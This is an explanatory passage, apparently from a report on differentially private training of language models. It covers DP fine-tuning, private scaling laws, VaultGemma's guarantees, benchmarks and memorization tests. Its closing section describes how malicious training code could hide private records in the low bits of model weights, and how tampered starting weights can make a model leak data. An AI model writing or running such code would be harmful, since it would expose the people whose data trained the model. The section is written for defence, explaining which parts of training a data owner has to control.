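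They also tested whether training fewer parameters helped. They had GPT-2 turn restaurant data into sentences and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. At ε = 8, full fine-tuning, which trains all 125 million parameters, scored 63.2. LoRA, which trained only 0.15 million, scored 63.4, even though the noise vector in full fine-tuning was nearly 30 times as long for the same σ and C. Without privacy, full fine-tuning scored 69.5. A model trained from scratch at ε = 8 scored 24.2, so pre-training mattered far more than the number of trained parameters.

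*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) also found that larger models did significantly better, in experiments that trained only a tiny fraction of each model's parameters.

A likely explanation is that fine-tuning needs to move the weights in only a few of the millions of available directions. Suppose a model has a million parameters, but changes to the weights affect the loss only along 100 directions. The noise vector is 1,000σC long, but the part along those 100 directions is only √100 · σC, or 10σC. Adding more parameters would lengthen the noise vector without increasing the noise along those 100 directions.

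Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, proved that for convex problems, the error bound does not depend on the number of parameters if the gradients shrink fast enough outside a few main directions, even if they never reach exactly zero there.

They then fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of a small language model to classify film reviews. At ε = 8, its accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They identified the main directions of the gradients over 2,000 training steps, then trained again using only the part of each gradient that lay along the top 10, 20 or 100 of these directions. They still added noise in all 7 million dimensions. With 100 directions, the model recovered its original performance.

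This is good evidence for one model on one easy task, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and the researchers call the evidence incomplete. A task that requires a model to learn many new facts may need more directions.

More recent results show that private fine-tuning still lowers performance. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares Google's Gemma 2 2B with VaultGemma. At ε = 8, private fine-tuning lowered Gemma's scores by 3 to 11 points out of 100 on four performance measures, and VaultGemma's by 7 to 29. Gemma is larger, but it was also pre-trained without differential privacy, so size may not explain why its scores fell less.

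Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowered scores by at most about 2 more points for Gemma and 3 for VaultGemma. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 3 limits the true-positive rate of membership inference to 2%, whereas ε = 8 sets no useful limit. A developer who has already accepted the loss from DP at ε = 8 may therefore gain a lot of protection for little further loss.

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model may already have memorized private text from the web, and adding noise during fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

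### Smaller models and more data in pre-training

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how differential privacy changes the best use of a computing budget when pre-training from scratch. They trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and without noise, then used the results to estimate the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size and number of training steps.

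For the same amount of computation, the best model under differential privacy was usually at least ten times smaller than without it. For example, with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. The remaining computation is better used for larger batches and more training steps.

Differential privacy also changes the best number of training tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla recipe uses 20, while McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 was typically best for ε between 1 and 10. Their figures count a token each time the model trains on it, so they don't all represent new data. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful guarantee against membership inference, the best ratio behaved more like it did at ε = 1 than in ordinary training.

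Extra computation eventually stops lowering the loss. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Reducing it further requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model efficiently could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

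These estimates extrapolate beyond the experiments, which used a fixed batch size of 1,024 and models trained to fill in missing words. But the VaultGemma team adapted the method for a model that predicts the next token, and forecast its final loss to within 1%.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open-weight language model pre-trained entirely with DP. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has 1 billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under this guarantee, no attack with an FPR of 0.1% can identify more than about 0.74% of the training sequences as members.

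VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences, for a total of 53 trillion tokens. That is roughly four passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset and 53,000 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the same computation could have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters without differential privacy, using the Chinchilla recipe.

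The team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with the largest GPT-2:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

DP may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe. The large difference on TriviaQA is consistent with DP making rare facts hard to learn. The training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few sequences much as it treats a private detail.

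*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in the factual accuracy of generated text. On one set of topics about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 40%, about the same as GPT-2, while Gemma 3 1B scored 50%.

VaultGemma appears to have no larger open successor. Sinha (2026), one of its developers, still used it as the example of DP at production scale in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. So there is no direct evidence of how well DP pre-training works at the size of today's leading models.

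### Repeated text and the choice of a record

DP protects one record at a time, so it offers much less protection to text that many records share. If a passage appears in five records, removing each one can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε. With ε = 2, the total factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the allowance for δ grows too. At an FPR of 0.1%, the guarantee then places no useful limit on membership inference.

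Two tests of memorization in VaultGemma gave different results. Its developers prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, checked the next 50, and detected no memorization. They did detect memorization in every ordinary Gemma model they tested. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

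This is consistent with the guarantee, which treats each copy as a separate record. It also doesn't prove that VaultGemma memorized every passage it completed, because Diwan and colleagues had no access to its training data and some passages may be predictable. Their 200 queries for contact details also produced two answers that matched real people, but they caution that this doesn't prove memorization either.

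The choice of what counts as a record can matter as much as ε. VaultGemma's records are 1,024-token sequences, so a long document spans several of them, and its developers sampled some documents up to seven times. A person who wrote hundreds of web pages therefore gets much weaker protection than the published ε suggests. McKenna and colleagues note that a developer may need to treat all of one user's data as a single record. The guarantee then covers everything that person wrote, but each record is hidden among fewer others, so training needs more noise or more users.

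### When the training code is hostile

A differential privacy guarantee must cover everything the training code does, including everything it writes to the model file. If malicious code runs DP-SGD and then copies patient records into the low-order bits of the weights, the whole procedure is not differentially private, whatever ε the code reports. A standard membership audit could miss this because the hidden bits barely affect the model's answers.

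Planted starting weights are less dangerous when the training code has not been tampered with. Feng and Tramèr's tampered models leaked almost as much as DP allowed, but did not exceed that limit. To rely on the limit, a data owner has to control the code that reads the records, clips the gradients, adds the noise and saves the finished model.
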